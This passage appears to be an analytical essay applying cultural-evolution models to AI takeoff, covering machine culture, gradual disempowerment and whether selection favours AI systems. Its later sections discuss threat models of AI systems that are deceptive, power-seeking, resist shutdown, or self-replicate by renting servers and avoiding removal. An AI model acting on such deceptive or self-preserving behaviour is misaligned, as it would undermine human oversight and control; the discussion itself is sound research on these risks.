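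Henrich's equation does not predict the advantage of partly connected groups. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd, among others, found that too much contact can slow accumulation. In a fully connected group, everyone soon adopts the best current solution, and approaches that need longer to mature die out. Henrich and Muthukrishna give the example of electric cars, which made up more than a third of American car production in 1900 but almost disappeared for a century after Ford brought out the Model T in 1908.

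### Exponentials, ceilings and bursts

In Henrich's model, average skill rises by the same amount in every generation. But the historian Derek Price found that the number of scientific papers in a typical field doubles every 10 to 15 years. In *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008) concluded that culture grows exponentially only if existing culture makes people more creative, and that better transmission isn't enough by itself.

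A small change in how much old ideas help with new ones, or in how fast people forget, can turn a plateau into exponential growth. For example, suppose people invent ten things a year, however much they already know, and forget 1 percent of their stock of inventions each year. The stock stops growing at 1,000, when they forget as many as they invent. Now suppose existing inventions also inspire new ones, at a rate of 3 percent of the stock each year. The stock then grows by at least 2 percent a year, without limit. If the inspiration rate is only 0.5 percent, the stock stops growing at 2,000.

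A ceiling also appears if knowledge becomes harder to learn as it accumulates. In *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Mesoudi (2011) multiplied the copying loss α in Henrich's equation by the current level of skill. Progress then stops when skill reaches β(0.577 + ln N)/α. With Mesoudi's values (N = 100 people, α = 0.2 and β = 0.05), the ceiling is 1.3 units, and the remaining distance shrinks by 20 percent each generation. A population of 10,000 has a ceiling of 2.45 units, less than twice as high.

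Mesoudi also simulated individuals who must learn skills in a fixed order, as students learn arithmetic before algebra. Each person has 1,000 units of effort per lifetime. Copying a skill takes 5 units, and trying to invent one takes 10, so someone who copies 200 skills has no effort left to invent the next. A larger population helps only up to a point, because each step has 100 possible solutions, and once about 100 people are searching, somebody will probably find the best one.

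There is some evidence that learning does get harder as knowledge accumulates. Mesoudi cites an analysis by the economist Benjamin Jones, in which the age at which scientists and inventors were most likely to make a major contribution rose from about 32 in 1900 to 38 in 2000, mainly because they trained for longer. In Britain, master's students in mathematics learn nothing that mathematicians discovered after about 1900. But knowledge can also make learning and invention easier, as new instruments and the printing press did. When Mesoudi added this effect to the simulation, complexity rose slowly, took off and then levelled out as the effort required reached the minimum he had set. So the same model can produce takeoff or stagnation, depending on whether learning and invention get easier or harder.

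In *Evolution in leaps*, Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2015) explain bursts of invention by treating inventions as several kinds of event. A "lucky leap", such as the first fishing net, doesn't depend on what people already have. It makes up to 20 further tools worth inventing, such as weights to sink the net, and can also combine with older tools. In one of their simulations, each of 100 people has a 0.2 percent chance of a leap at every time step, which gives one leap every five steps on average. If leaps are the only source of tools and nobody forgets any, the number of tools grows at a steady rate. If people forget some, it levels off. If leaps are rare but people quickly work out the tools that go with them, long quiet periods alternate with bursts.

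If each leap can combine with every existing tool, and 20 percent of the combinations are useful, each leap adds about a fifth to the stock of tools. Leaps at a steady rate then make the stock grow exponentially. Combination also makes forgetting more harmful, because a population that loses a tool also loses the tools that depend on it. The risk is greatest for knowledge that only a few specialists hold, so Kolodny and colleagues propose an "effective cultural population size", which can be far below the number of people.

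Bursts can have other causes, so a burst in the record is weak evidence about what caused it. *Game-Changing Innovations*, a later paper, suggests that waiting for leaps explains small, frequent bursts better than major upheavals, which may come from inventions that alter the conditions of cultural evolution. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* extends the model to several populations and finds that more contact between them can set off a large burst. Vidiella, Carrignon and colleagues (2022), in *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change*, explain sudden change without great leaps. In their model, people stay with popular practices if they can't see clearly which ones work best, and change comes suddenly when something overcomes the habit.

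In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) simulate how the accuracy of copying affects cumulative culture. Each simulated culture starts with two of ten possible basic traits and goes through 5,000 events. In each event, it invents a basic trait, combines two traits, modifies one or loses one. Lewis and Laland use the rate of loss to represent copying accuracy, because traits that people copy badly soon disappear. They found that a small reduction in losses could start cumulative culture, and that combining traits contributed more to it than inventing new ones.

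This sharp threshold is partly a result of the model's design. Every event adds or removes a trait, so a culture tends to shrink if more than half of the events are losses. At a loss rate of 60 percent it soon has little left, while at 40 percent it could gain up to 1,000 traits by the end of the simulation. Lewis and Laland found broadly similar results when they varied the rates independently. A different model in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018) also has a threshold. In a population that already relies on learning from others, cumulative culture evolves under a wide range of conditions once copying is more than 85 percent accurate. If most individuals start out learning alone, copying has to be almost perfect.

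### What exact copying would do

These researchers all modelled human culture, so applying their equations to AI is an extrapolation, and the resulting numbers are illustrations rather than estimates.

An AI model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A company can copy the weights perfectly, so α is zero. But Henrich notes that perfect replication makes β zero as well. The right-hand side of his equation is then zero for any N, which means that making even a million exact copies of the best system adds no new abilities.

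The copies' results vary again when the copies do different work. If α stays at zero and the results vary even slightly, the threshold disappears and even a small pool of copies makes progress. For example, 10,000 human researchers with β = 1 and α = 8 would improve by 1.8 units per round, and a million AI copies whose results vary a tenth as much (β = 0.1) would improve by 1.4 units. Doubling the number of copies would add 0.07 units, whereas doubling the spread of their results would add 1.4. A company would need nearly two million times as many copies to get that larger gain from numbers alone.

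Companies can increase the spread by giving copies different instructions, tools or training data, or by mixing models from several developers. Only variety in the quality of results matters in the equation, so copies that phrase the same idea in different ways add nothing. Someone also has to recognise the best result. If test scores follow a bell curve and half of their variation is luck, only half of the top scorer's lead is real on average.

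What a copy learns during a task isn't in the weights, and some of it can be lost when the copy writes it down or developers train it into the next model. For this kind of knowledge, α is above zero, so the threshold applies again. A drop in the number of copies would still do less harm than Tasmania's isolation did, because written notes survive even when nobody is using them.

Mesoudi compared people who copy everything the most successful individual does with people who choose the best solution for each skill separately. The first group reached a lower ceiling, because bad solutions spread along with good ones and later skills depended on them. This problem was worse when invention was easy, because one successful individual could then pass on several new habits at once, some of them poor. An AI company that builds each system on a copy of the last one resembles the first group, though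 it can retrain the copy to remove faults it finds.

If the results on partly connected groups also apply to AI, AI workers that immediately share every discovery might settle on one approach too early. But ten separate teams of 100 would each advance more slowly at first than a single group of 1,000, because in the equation the best of 100 workers is 4.6β above average and the best of 1,000 is 6.9β above. The separate teams would overtake the single group only if one of them was following an approach that the single group would have dropped.

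Exact copying helps most clearly with the limit in Mesoudi's simulation, where learning existing skills leaves people less effort for inventing new ones. A human field has to train every researcher from childhood, whereas developers train a model once, and each copy starts with everything it learned. In the simulation, a person who could copy skills without effort would have all 1,000 units of effort left for invention. Each attempt takes 10 units and about half of the attempts are useless, so that person would invent about 50 new skills in a lifetime. Skills would then accumulate without a ceiling, but at a steady rate. Progress would accelerate if invention also took less effort, and slow down if each new skill took more attempts. In AI research, an attempt is often an experiment that needs chips, electricity and time, and copying the model that does the research doesn't reduce how much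 of these each experiment needs.

The Kolodny model suggests that AI could make progress more uneven. Suppose that a lucky leap comes once a decade and that people then take eight years to develop the ten tools that follow from it. If AI did the follow-up work in a month, all 11 tools would arrive in a burst, and almost ten years would pass before the next one. The average would still be 11 tools a decade, so a forecaster who extrapolated from the burst would expect far too much progress. Faster follow-up would raise the long-run rate only if it also made leaps more frequent, or if the new tools combined with old ones often enough to produce further growth.

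### Logarithm or power law?

In the power law used in takeoff models, N^λ, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by a fixed factor, whereas in Henrich's equation it adds a fixed amount. The two are comparable if each extra unit of skill multiplies the efficiency of AI software by a fixed factor, because linear growth in skill then produces exponential growth in efficiency. The table shows how much faster progress would be than with 10,000 researchers, assuming α is eight times β in Henrich's equation.

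| Researchers | Logarithmic | Power law, λ = 0.3 | Power law, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 10 |
| 100,000,000 | 6.2 | 16 | 100 |

Up to a million researchers, the logarithm is hard to distinguish from a power law with λ = 0.3, and historical data on human research could fit either. The two curves diverge when the workforce grows ten-thousandfold, which has not happened quickly in any human field but which AI might make possible.

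The choice also affects whether an intelligence explosion can happen. Suppose that there are 10,000 AI researchers, that copying is perfect, and that a tenfold improvement in software allows ten times as many copies but also makes ideas harder to find, which cuts the pace of progress by 37 percent (a β of 0.2 in the growth equation). With λ at 0.5, the extra copies multiply the pace by 3.2, so progress doubles in speed overall. With a logarithm, they raise it by only 24 percent, which is too little to offset the 37 percent cut, so progress slows down. A logarithm grows more slowly than any power, so with a logarithm more copies can't sustain an acceleration for long if ideas keep getting harder to find. Better software could still sustain one by making each researcher more capable.

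How progress scales with the number of researchers depends partly on how rare very good ideas are. Henrich's model gives a logarithm because each further step up in quality is rarer by the same factor. If an idea twice as good is always four times as rare, the quality of the best of N ideas grows as N^0.5. If it is ten times as rare, the exponent is 0.3. The scaling also depends on whether researchers compete or divide the labour. Only the best net-maker counts in Henrich's model, but if a thousand researchers solve a thousand separate problems, and all the solutions are useful together, progress is closer to proportional to the number of researchers. The American patent data suggest this, since output per person rose with population. But a patent count adds up inventions of very unequal value, and is a poor measure of how good the best one was.

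AI companies could test this more directly than historians can. A company could try 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents on the same research problem, with the same time and the same total computing power for experiments. It would need this wide a range because doubling the number of agents would not distinguish a logarithm from a power law. If progress doubled between 10 and 100 agents, a logarithm fitted to those two results would predict three times the original progress with 1,000 agents and four times with 10,000, while a power law would predict four times and eight times. Records of individual attempts would show how quickly good ideas become rarer, and a second run with a mixture of different models would show how much variety adds.

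## What changes when machines take part in cultural evolution?

Models of cumulative culture assume that people do the inventing, copying and choosing. Machines now do some of each, so forecasters who apply these models to the next few decades need to know how much difference that makes. Most of the experimental evidence comes from board games and small puzzles, and it is stronger on whether people learn from machines than on whether machines can build on one another's discoveries for many generations.

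### Variation, transmission and selection

In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) define machine culture as culture that machines mediate or generate. They argue that machines are changing variation, transmission and selection all at once, and later researchers have adopted their framework. They compare these changes to Europe between 1300 and 1600, when Chinese gunpowder changed warfare (variation), the printing press spread texts (transmission) and a revived taste for Classical ideals changed what people valued (selection). They expect rapid and major effects when such changes coincide. The European changes took up to three centuries, so the comparison is more useful for predicting the size of the effects than their timing.

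A clear case of machines adding new variation is AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In the second game, it played a move (move 37) that it estimated a human would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. AlphaGo first imitated human games, then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and still surpassed human play. The variation that image generators add is more modest. OpenAI's DALL·E could draw an armchair in the shape of an avocado, but people had supplied both concepts, and researchers still debate whether such machines can get beyond the limits of human culture.

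Chatbots have changed transmission. A student who asks ChatGPT to explain a theorem learns from a compressed record of what many people have written, and may also pick up the chatbot's mistakes. Recommender systems have changed selection. If two people have enjoyed the same films, a recommender may offer one of them a book the other liked. This affects how many people read the book without altering the book itself. Recommenders also affect transmission by suggesting whom to follow or work with, which influences who learns from whom. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) asks how much cultural diversity platforms give up when they try to keep users engaged.

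### How Go players changed

Go offers an unusually good record of people learning from machines, because archives preserve professional games move by move and a strong program can grade each move. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo, a superhuman program, to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They compared the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's preferred move. The quality of human play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose steeply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017.

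The team also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence missing from all earlier games. That move should come later as the archive grows, because the archive contains more sequences, but after 2016 it came earlier. The difference in quality between novel and familiar moves also shrank. Before superhuman programs, a novel move scored about 0.61 points lower than a familiar one on the team's index of quality. Afterwards the gap was about 0.09 points, because familiar moves had improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11.

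Players are unlikely to have improved only by memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues set aside the 40 percent or so of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice, and found a similar improvement in the rest. Moves 21 to 50 also got better, although 99 percent of games have left all recorded sequences by move 21. Players also replied better to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line. These tests don't show how much players understood, since someone can absorb a general style of play without knowing why it works.

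KataGo might also favour players who have learned to play like it. This is probably a minor problem, because the best programs are so much stronger than people. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) reports that AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185, while no human has passed 3,900. By the standard formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

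Beheim found much less change than Shin's team did. He analysed 118,348 Go games between people from 1600 to 2024 and measured the variety in their first two moves as an effective number of openings. Two openings that players use equally often count as 2, but if one of them accounts for 90 percent of games, the pair counts as only 1.4. The year-to-year change in openings spiked in 2018 and then fell back to its level before AlphaGo. No new family of openings appeared. By this measure, the young professionals who experimented with radically new openings in the early 1930s changed the game more than AlphaGo did.

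The two studies are compatible because Shin's team looked at the first 60 moves, and players can open in the usual way and still play the next fifty moves better. Players also had little reason to abandon their openings, since AlphaGo Zero and similar programs had arrived at many of the same ones without training on human games. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, a 2022 paper, cites research on 300 years of matches in which people increasingly chose the moves that such a program would choose, with agreement rising steeply from 2017, when a program of this kind became public.

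Go therefore provides some evidence that machines can end a long plateau in human skill, but less evidence that they cause a lasting acceleration. Beheim finds that the pace of change in openings has slowed since its brief peak, and chess had a similar history. Human skill rose noticeably after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, but later and much stronger chess programs have not caused comparable disruptions.

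### Do people keep what machines discover?

Professional Go players can consult a Go program every day, so it takes experiments, not the record, to show whether people would preserve its discoveries without it. In the first controlled experiment of this kind, also from 2022, people imitated an AI system's better but unintuitive solution. According to *Sample Project*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's description of the research, later learners did not adopt it.

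Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, found a more lasting effect. They recruited 1,155 people to play a game in which each player makes ten moves through a network, collecting points along the way. The best strategy is to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid early losses, so the researchers expected few to find it. A learning program found it in under five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks, while people had time for six.

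The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. Players in later generations could see how well some of the previous generation had scored, choose one to learn from, and copy that player's moves before trying alone. They knew that some of the players they could learn from might be machines, but not which ones.

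Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. People in all 15 mixed populations learned it from the machines, and nine of those populations still had it in the last generation. Between 30 and 50 percent of the players in each generation could describe the strategy in writing, so these players had done more than copy moves.

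The team concludes that a discovery lasts if people would rarely make it themselves, can learn it and can easily see that it works. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, fails the second condition, that people can learn the discovery. Biologists use its results, but it has not given them new intuitions about how proteins fold. If most AI discoveries are like this, people may become more dependent on machines while their own skills hardly improve.

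The experiment resembles Henrich's account of Tasmania. The machines provided an expert that eight people would almost never have produced, and some of the skill was then lost through imperfect copying. The mixed populations' advantage over the all-human ones fell from about 405 points in the first generation that learned from the machines to about 229 points three generations later. The groups were small, so larger ones might have lost less. But the researchers designed the task around a single trick that was hard to find and easy to recognise. Players had little chance to build on the trick, so the study mainly shows how well groups preserve a skill, and is weak evidence about how they accumulate improvements.

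### Machines that learn from machines

For AI takeoff, it matters more whether machines can accumulate knowledge among themselves. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* with reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. Each new generation could watch the best agent of the previous one, but less and less often as its training went on. The agents earned rewards only for their own performance, not for imitation, so they had to learn when copying was worthwhile.

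The tasks were simple. Agents had to work out a hidden sequence of digits, find goals in the right order on a seven-by-seven grid while seeing only a small patch of it, or plan a short route between cities whose positions were partly hidden. In one version, a generation lasted a single episode, and agents accumulated knowledge in their short-term memory while their weights stayed fixed. In the other, each generation was a complete training run from random weights.

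In both versions, a chain of generations outperformed a single agent with the same total experience, so the advantage didn't come from extra practice. Some of it came from starting afresh. A network that trains for a long time tends to settle too early on what it learned first, and Cook and colleagues found that resetting part of a single agent's network also helped. Combining resets with generations worked best, so social learning probably contributed too.

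The agents could also rely too much on copying. During training, they learned alongside an expert that had information they lacked, and the researchers varied how often the expert made mistakes. Agents that trained with a nearly perfect expert explored too little, and their later generations accumulated less. An expert that behaved almost at random did not help either. This fits the earlier argument that perfect copies add nothing unless their results vary.

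When each generation in a chain was a full training run on the route-planning task, two generations beat a single agent with five generations' worth of training, but later generations added little. The researchers' program also picked the best agent in each generation by its score, and most questions in real research have no such score. The experiment shows that learning agents can accumulate skill in a small world with a clear measure of success, which is much less than open-ended cumulative culture.

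Language models pass on text rather than demonstrations. In 2023 Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield had ChatGPT retell stories from psychology experiments on people. It tended to keep the same kinds of content as people do, such as threats, social information and details that fit gender stereotypes. In 2024 Jérémy Perez and colleagues had language models play a telephone game in which each model rewrote the text it received and passed it to the next. Biases too small to notice in a single rewrite built up, and texts drifted towards typical levels of qualities such as positivity and difficulty. The drift was stronger when the instructions gave the models more freedom. Both studies tracked how content changes as it is passed on, but neither included a task on which later texts could be better than earlier ones.

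*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) argues that groups of language-model agents already meet the conditions for evolution by natural selection. Their behaviour varies, for instance, because developers use different base models and prompts. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in one incident had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files, which is large-scale transmission but not accumulation across generations. To demonstrate accumulation, researchers would have to have each group of agents pass its notes and tools to a new group, many times over, and show that the last group did better than agents that had used the same total computing power without inheriting anything.

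### Convergence and lost variety

Machines could slow cultural evolution if they make everyone's ideas more alike. *The sterile society*, an August 2026 paper, calls AI tools the most advanced "hyperselection engines" so far. These engines promote whatever attracted attention last time, people produce more of it, and the next round starts from a narrower range of ideas. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) see another cause in how developers train large models. The models learn to reproduce what is typical, so they are most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones.

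Both arguments are plausible, but neither is empirical evidence. Beheim's data on Go openings allow a partial check, and they suggest that connection between people reduced variety more than AI did, at least in the first two moves of one game. Openings were least varied in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory, and variety rose moderately when superhuman programs arrived. Over the longer run, variety was highest when players belonged to many small communities, and it fell as the internet merged them into a few large ones. The largest player populations had the least varied openings on record.

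AI could still have a similar effect by connecting everyone to the same adviser. If a million researchers ask one model which experiments are promising, they may end up with the same shortlist even if they never speak to each other. Farrell and colleagues suggest that developers could counteract this by building models with different perspectives and letting them debate. This would make the models somewhat less accurate on typical questions, and companies that compete on test scores have little reason to accept lower accuracy.

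Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* that AI is making the future of culture harder to forecast, because the models that describe a culture now also act within it and change it. Finance has a similar problem, since a widely believed forecast of a bank's collapse can cause it. For AI forecasters, this means that cultural data from before about 2022 may be a poor guide to how ideas spread now. Convergence ought to make culture easier to predict, though, and they describe research that maps a scientific field from its publications and can then predict which papers will have close counterparts published by other researchers at almost the same time.

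### Large models as cultural technologies

Farrell and colleagues see large models as a new way for people to use information that other people have gathered, comparable to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. They reject the view that these models are intelligent agents on their way to superintelligence. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number and loses most of the detail, and a language model does something similar with text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants and the judgments of the workers who rated the model's answers.

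On this view, AI can transform society without a takeoff. Farrell and colleagues give no timetable, but their comparisons suggest that the effects will unfold over decades and depend on what people build around the technology. People inside and outside the industries worked for a long time to establish editors and libel laws for print, and deposit insurance and regulators for markets. Progress should also be continuous, because models depend on human knowledge and can't get far beyond it. Farrell and colleagues worry more about concentration. A few companies own the models, and they can profit from cheap access to other people's work while the writers and researchers who produce it earn less.

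Classifying large models as cultural technologies does not by itself rule out a takeoff. Writing and print were cultural technologies too, and they made knowledge grow faster. If large models make researchers much more productive, including those who improve large models, the feedback loop in the growth equation can operate whether or not the models count as agents. Ruling out an explosion requires the further claim that models only reorganise what people already know.

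The claim that large models only summarize existing text has become harder to defend. In March 2025 Farrell and colleagues wrote that these models have no conception of truth and falsity and that scaling would not turn them into intelligent agents. But the mathematics that OpenAI published in October 2026 includes results with computer-checked proofs, which are hard to describe as summaries. Defenders can answer that the proof checker supplied the standard of truth and that mathematicians had created the field. Their view would be decisively undermined if AI systems kept producing verified discoveries in many fields, including ones that require experiments, while the amount of new human knowledge they receive stayed flat or fell.

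### An explosion of many minds

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect an intelligence explosion, but not the rise of a single superhuman mind. Like Farrell and his co-authors, who include Evans, they treat intelligence as something that societies have. They argue that every earlier intelligence explosion created a larger social unit of thought. Primate intelligence grew with the size of groups, language let knowledge accumulate, and writing and bureaucracy moved it into institutions. In their example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their effect on the wider economy, so in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was. They expect the next explosion to produce a society of billions of people and perhaps trillions of AI agents, with the agents copying themselves, dividing up tasks and recombining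 the results.

However, in 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues found that diet predicted primate brain size better than group size did. Henrich and Muthukrishna's idea of the collective brain is a better foundation for the argument, because it doesn't depend on why primate brains first grew.

For evidence about current AI, Evans and colleagues rely mainly on a study of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. When developers reward these models only for correct answers, their written reasoning starts to resemble a debate between several perspectives, with questions and corrections. Deliberately strengthening this pattern improved accuracy, so the debate seems to help the models reach correct answers. But the models learned from text full of human arguments, so debate may just be the most useful pattern available to them. All the perspectives also come from one model, so the finding is just as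 compatible with a single dominant system as with a society of many.

The network scientist Petter Holme replied to the essay in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He points out that groups also make people stupider, and that science now yields less for each unit of investment. He suggests, without claiming to have shown it, that collective intelligence may have brought knowledge to its present level and that collective stupidity may now cancel out any further gains. If so, societies of agents trained on our knowledge would face the same limit. But it would be a coincidence if the two effects balanced exactly. Takeoff models also already include diminishing returns, represented by β, and in these models enough extra effort can overcome them.

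Holme's other objection is stronger. He thinks we should stop arguing from analogies with human society, including the one he just made. Today's agents resemble us because they learned from us, but further optimisation could soon make them work very differently. Courtrooms and markets solve human problems, such as slow communication, private interests and skills that people cannot copy. A million agents that can share memories may need few such institutions, and may have problems that no human institution has had to solve.

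Evans and colleagues do not predict how fast AI will progress. Their account allows for fast change because agents can multiply quickly, but the pace would depend on how well people and agents organise themselves as well as on computing power. It implies continuity with earlier human history, though the creation of a new social unit could still seem abrupt to anyone inside it. They are too optimistic about the concentration of power. They expect intelligence to be spread over many minds, and they want AI systems in different branches of government to check one another and private companies. Yet a trillion agents could all run on chips owned by two or three companies, which could retrain them or switch them off.

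One could test their theory's prediction about organisation by giving the same total computing power to a lone system, a crowd of identical agents, and a structured group with different roles and underlying models. If the lone system keeps doing best on hard, open-ended research as computing power grows, the case for a social explosion is weak.

### Culture with fewer people in it

Jan Kulveit, who disputed Pope's account of the human past, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). He and his colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and the state even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a conspiracy among AI systems. They argue that these institutions serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions need human labour and thought. In the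 United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of GDP for over a century. If machines replace that labour, governments and companies will have less reason to care what people want.

Until now, ideas have needed human minds to survive, so those that nobody found useful, beautiful or comforting died out. Many harmful ideas still spread, but societies that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Once AI systems write, read, recommend and pass on much of a culture, an idea can spread because those systems tend to select and repeat it, even if people don't value it.

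Suppose people pass on idea A to 1.2 others on average and idea B to 0.8, while AI agents pass on A to 0.8 and B to 1.2. If agents make up 10 percent of the audience for both ideas, A spreads at an average rate of 1.16 and B at 0.84. If agents make up 60 percent, the rates are 0.96 and 1.04, so A dies out and B spreads, although neither people nor agents have changed their preferences. Agents might reach that share of transmission long before they outnumber people. If each agent passes things on a thousand times as often as a person, agents account for half of all transmission when there is only about one agent for every thousand people. Culture would then also change faster, because agents would pass on what they learn much sooner than people do.

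The 2026 experiment shows that machine influence can also be good for people. By the last generation of the mixed populations, every player had learned through a chain of demonstrators that began with a machine rather than a first-generation human. But players chose demonstrators by score, scores determined pay, and the populations earned more. The danger arises when selection is based on something other than people's interests. For example, a recommender that maximises viewing time can promote things that people watch and later wish they hadn't.

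Disempowerment of this kind could happen even if AI progresses slowly and continuously, so showing that a takeoff will be gradual does not rule it out. Competition drives it, because companies that keep people in charge of every decision lose business to those that don't. Wealth may become concentrated among the owners of AI, but Kulveit and colleagues also consider a world in which even the owners have handed most decisions to machines. They expect the losses of human influence to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further automation easier.

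Much of this depends on people failing to respond, and the local campaigns against data centres suggest that some people will respond. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that people can still campaign because they have wages, votes and an audience, and that the theory will be tested when these matter less. If they are right, human influence will decline first in the places and industries that automate most. It would count against the theory if AI systems came to produce and distribute most of a country's media while its citizens could still change what spreads, for example by voting for new rules on recommender systems and getting different recommendations as a result.

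## Is AI development Darwinian enough for the theory to apply?

Kulveit and his colleagues describe ideas that spread among AI systems, while other researchers treat the AI systems themselves as the evolving population. Most people in this debate accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions, since AI systems vary, inherit features from earlier ones and spread at different rates. But farmed wheat and drug-resistant bacteria also meet these conditions, and only the wheat evolved to suit people. The dispute is about whether AI is more like the wheat or the bacteria, and whether that could change.

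### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known argument that natural selection already acts on AI comes from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. It runs as follows:

1. Developers build many AI systems, and the systems differ.
2. Later systems keep features of earlier ones, because developers copy what worked.
3. Companies and customers adopt some systems more than others, so some features spread. This completes Lewontin's conditions.
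4. Natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour. Altruism evolves mainly among relatives or between partners who can return a favour, and humans would be neither to an AI that outperforms them at everything.
5. AI generations are far shorter than biological ones, so selection could produce selfish AI systems quickly.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on this argument, defines selfish traits as ones that expand AI's influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI that helps people build smarter but less interpretable successors behaves selfishly, even if it doesn't want anything, because people lose some control over those successors. This makes step 4 easier to accept, but the frightening part of the conclusion is about systems that resist shutdown, and a less interpretable system need not do that.

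As evidence of the trend, Hendrycks points to the move from symbolic AI, whose rules a programmer could read, to deep learning systems, whose abilities even their makers struggle to predict. He expects companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents to beat their rivals, and he thinks those agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. The history supports part of this argument, since developers gave up transparency, which many of them would have liked to keep, because opaque systems worked better. But it doesn't show that deceptive systems work better for the people who buy them.

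### Breeders and ecosystems

In an April 2026 PNAS paper on evolvable AI, Müller and colleagues draw a more conditional conclusion. In what they call a breeder scenario, humans decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, selection comes from the open environment, so a variant spreads if it is good at copying itself, getting computing power or avoiding removal. They expect cheating, parasitism and deception mainly in the ecosystem scenario.

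AI researchers already breed software. Programs such as Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt generate many versions of a language model's instructions, test them, and vary the best ones again. AutoML-Zero started with basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered core ideas of machine learning, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model rewrite one of them, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues think it is getting closer to the ecosystem scenario, because the agents also get better at rewriting agents. Boudry responds that humans choose the tests that largely determine which agents have offspring, and that none of the agents reproduces outside the laboratory. He is right about selection, but humans no longer produce most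 of the variation, so they control less of the process than a dog breeder who arranges each mating.

The evidence on ecosystems goes back more than thirty years, to Tom Ray's Tierra. Ray's first program was 80 instructions long and only copied itself. Soon there were parasites of 45 instructions that had lost the copying code and used a neighbour's instead. Being shorter, they could multiply faster as long as hosts were common. Resistant hosts spread next, followed by programs that exploited the parasites, and later by cooperators and cheats that lived off the cooperators. Ray had programmed none of this, and nothing in Tierra could intend to deceive.

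Avida, a later platform, is closer to breeding because its designers rewarded programs for performing logic tasks. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) describes these rewards as defined from outside. When researchers let hosts and parasites evolve together in Avida, the conflict repeatedly produced more complex functions. *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, 2026) found that the tasks an environment rewards shape how programs copy themselves, and that copying in turn changes how problem-solving evolves.

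These experiments are good evidence that unsupervised replication produces parasites and cheats, but much weaker evidence about how fast abilities would grow. In more than thirty years, no such system has evolved abilities close to those of a language model.

Müller and colleagues think evolving AI systems could avoid this slow start by acquiring functions ready-made. A bacterium can become resistant to an antibiotic by taking up a gene that evolved in a quite different lineage. Open Forum describes an AI equivalent, in which a language model would work out which function it needs to survive and copy itself, then find code that provides it. For example, an agent that needed to rent a server could use code that programmers have already published, instead of evolving the skill through thousands of small changes. Developers also share adapters, small sets of extra weights that give an existing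 model a new skill, and they merge several models into one.

The three authors argue that such systems could become dangerous before AI reaches human level, and that the more important milestone may be the point at which AI systems are complex enough to evolve further complexity. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but manipulates the mammals it infects. Their other example is cyanobacteria, which filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier life. The examples show that harm doesn't require intelligence, but they give little indication of how long evolution would take to produce harmful software, since rabies and photosynthesis both evolved over enormous numbers of generations.

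### Darwinian spaces

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept the first three steps of Hendrycks's argument but think Lewontin's conditions are too loose to support the fourth. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions instead of dividing them into Darwinian and non-Darwinian. One dimension is how accurately individuals are copied. Another is how much an individual's success depends on its own features rather than on accident. Godfrey-Smith also considers whether small changes in design usually make small differences to fitness, because gradual evolution works poorly when they don't.

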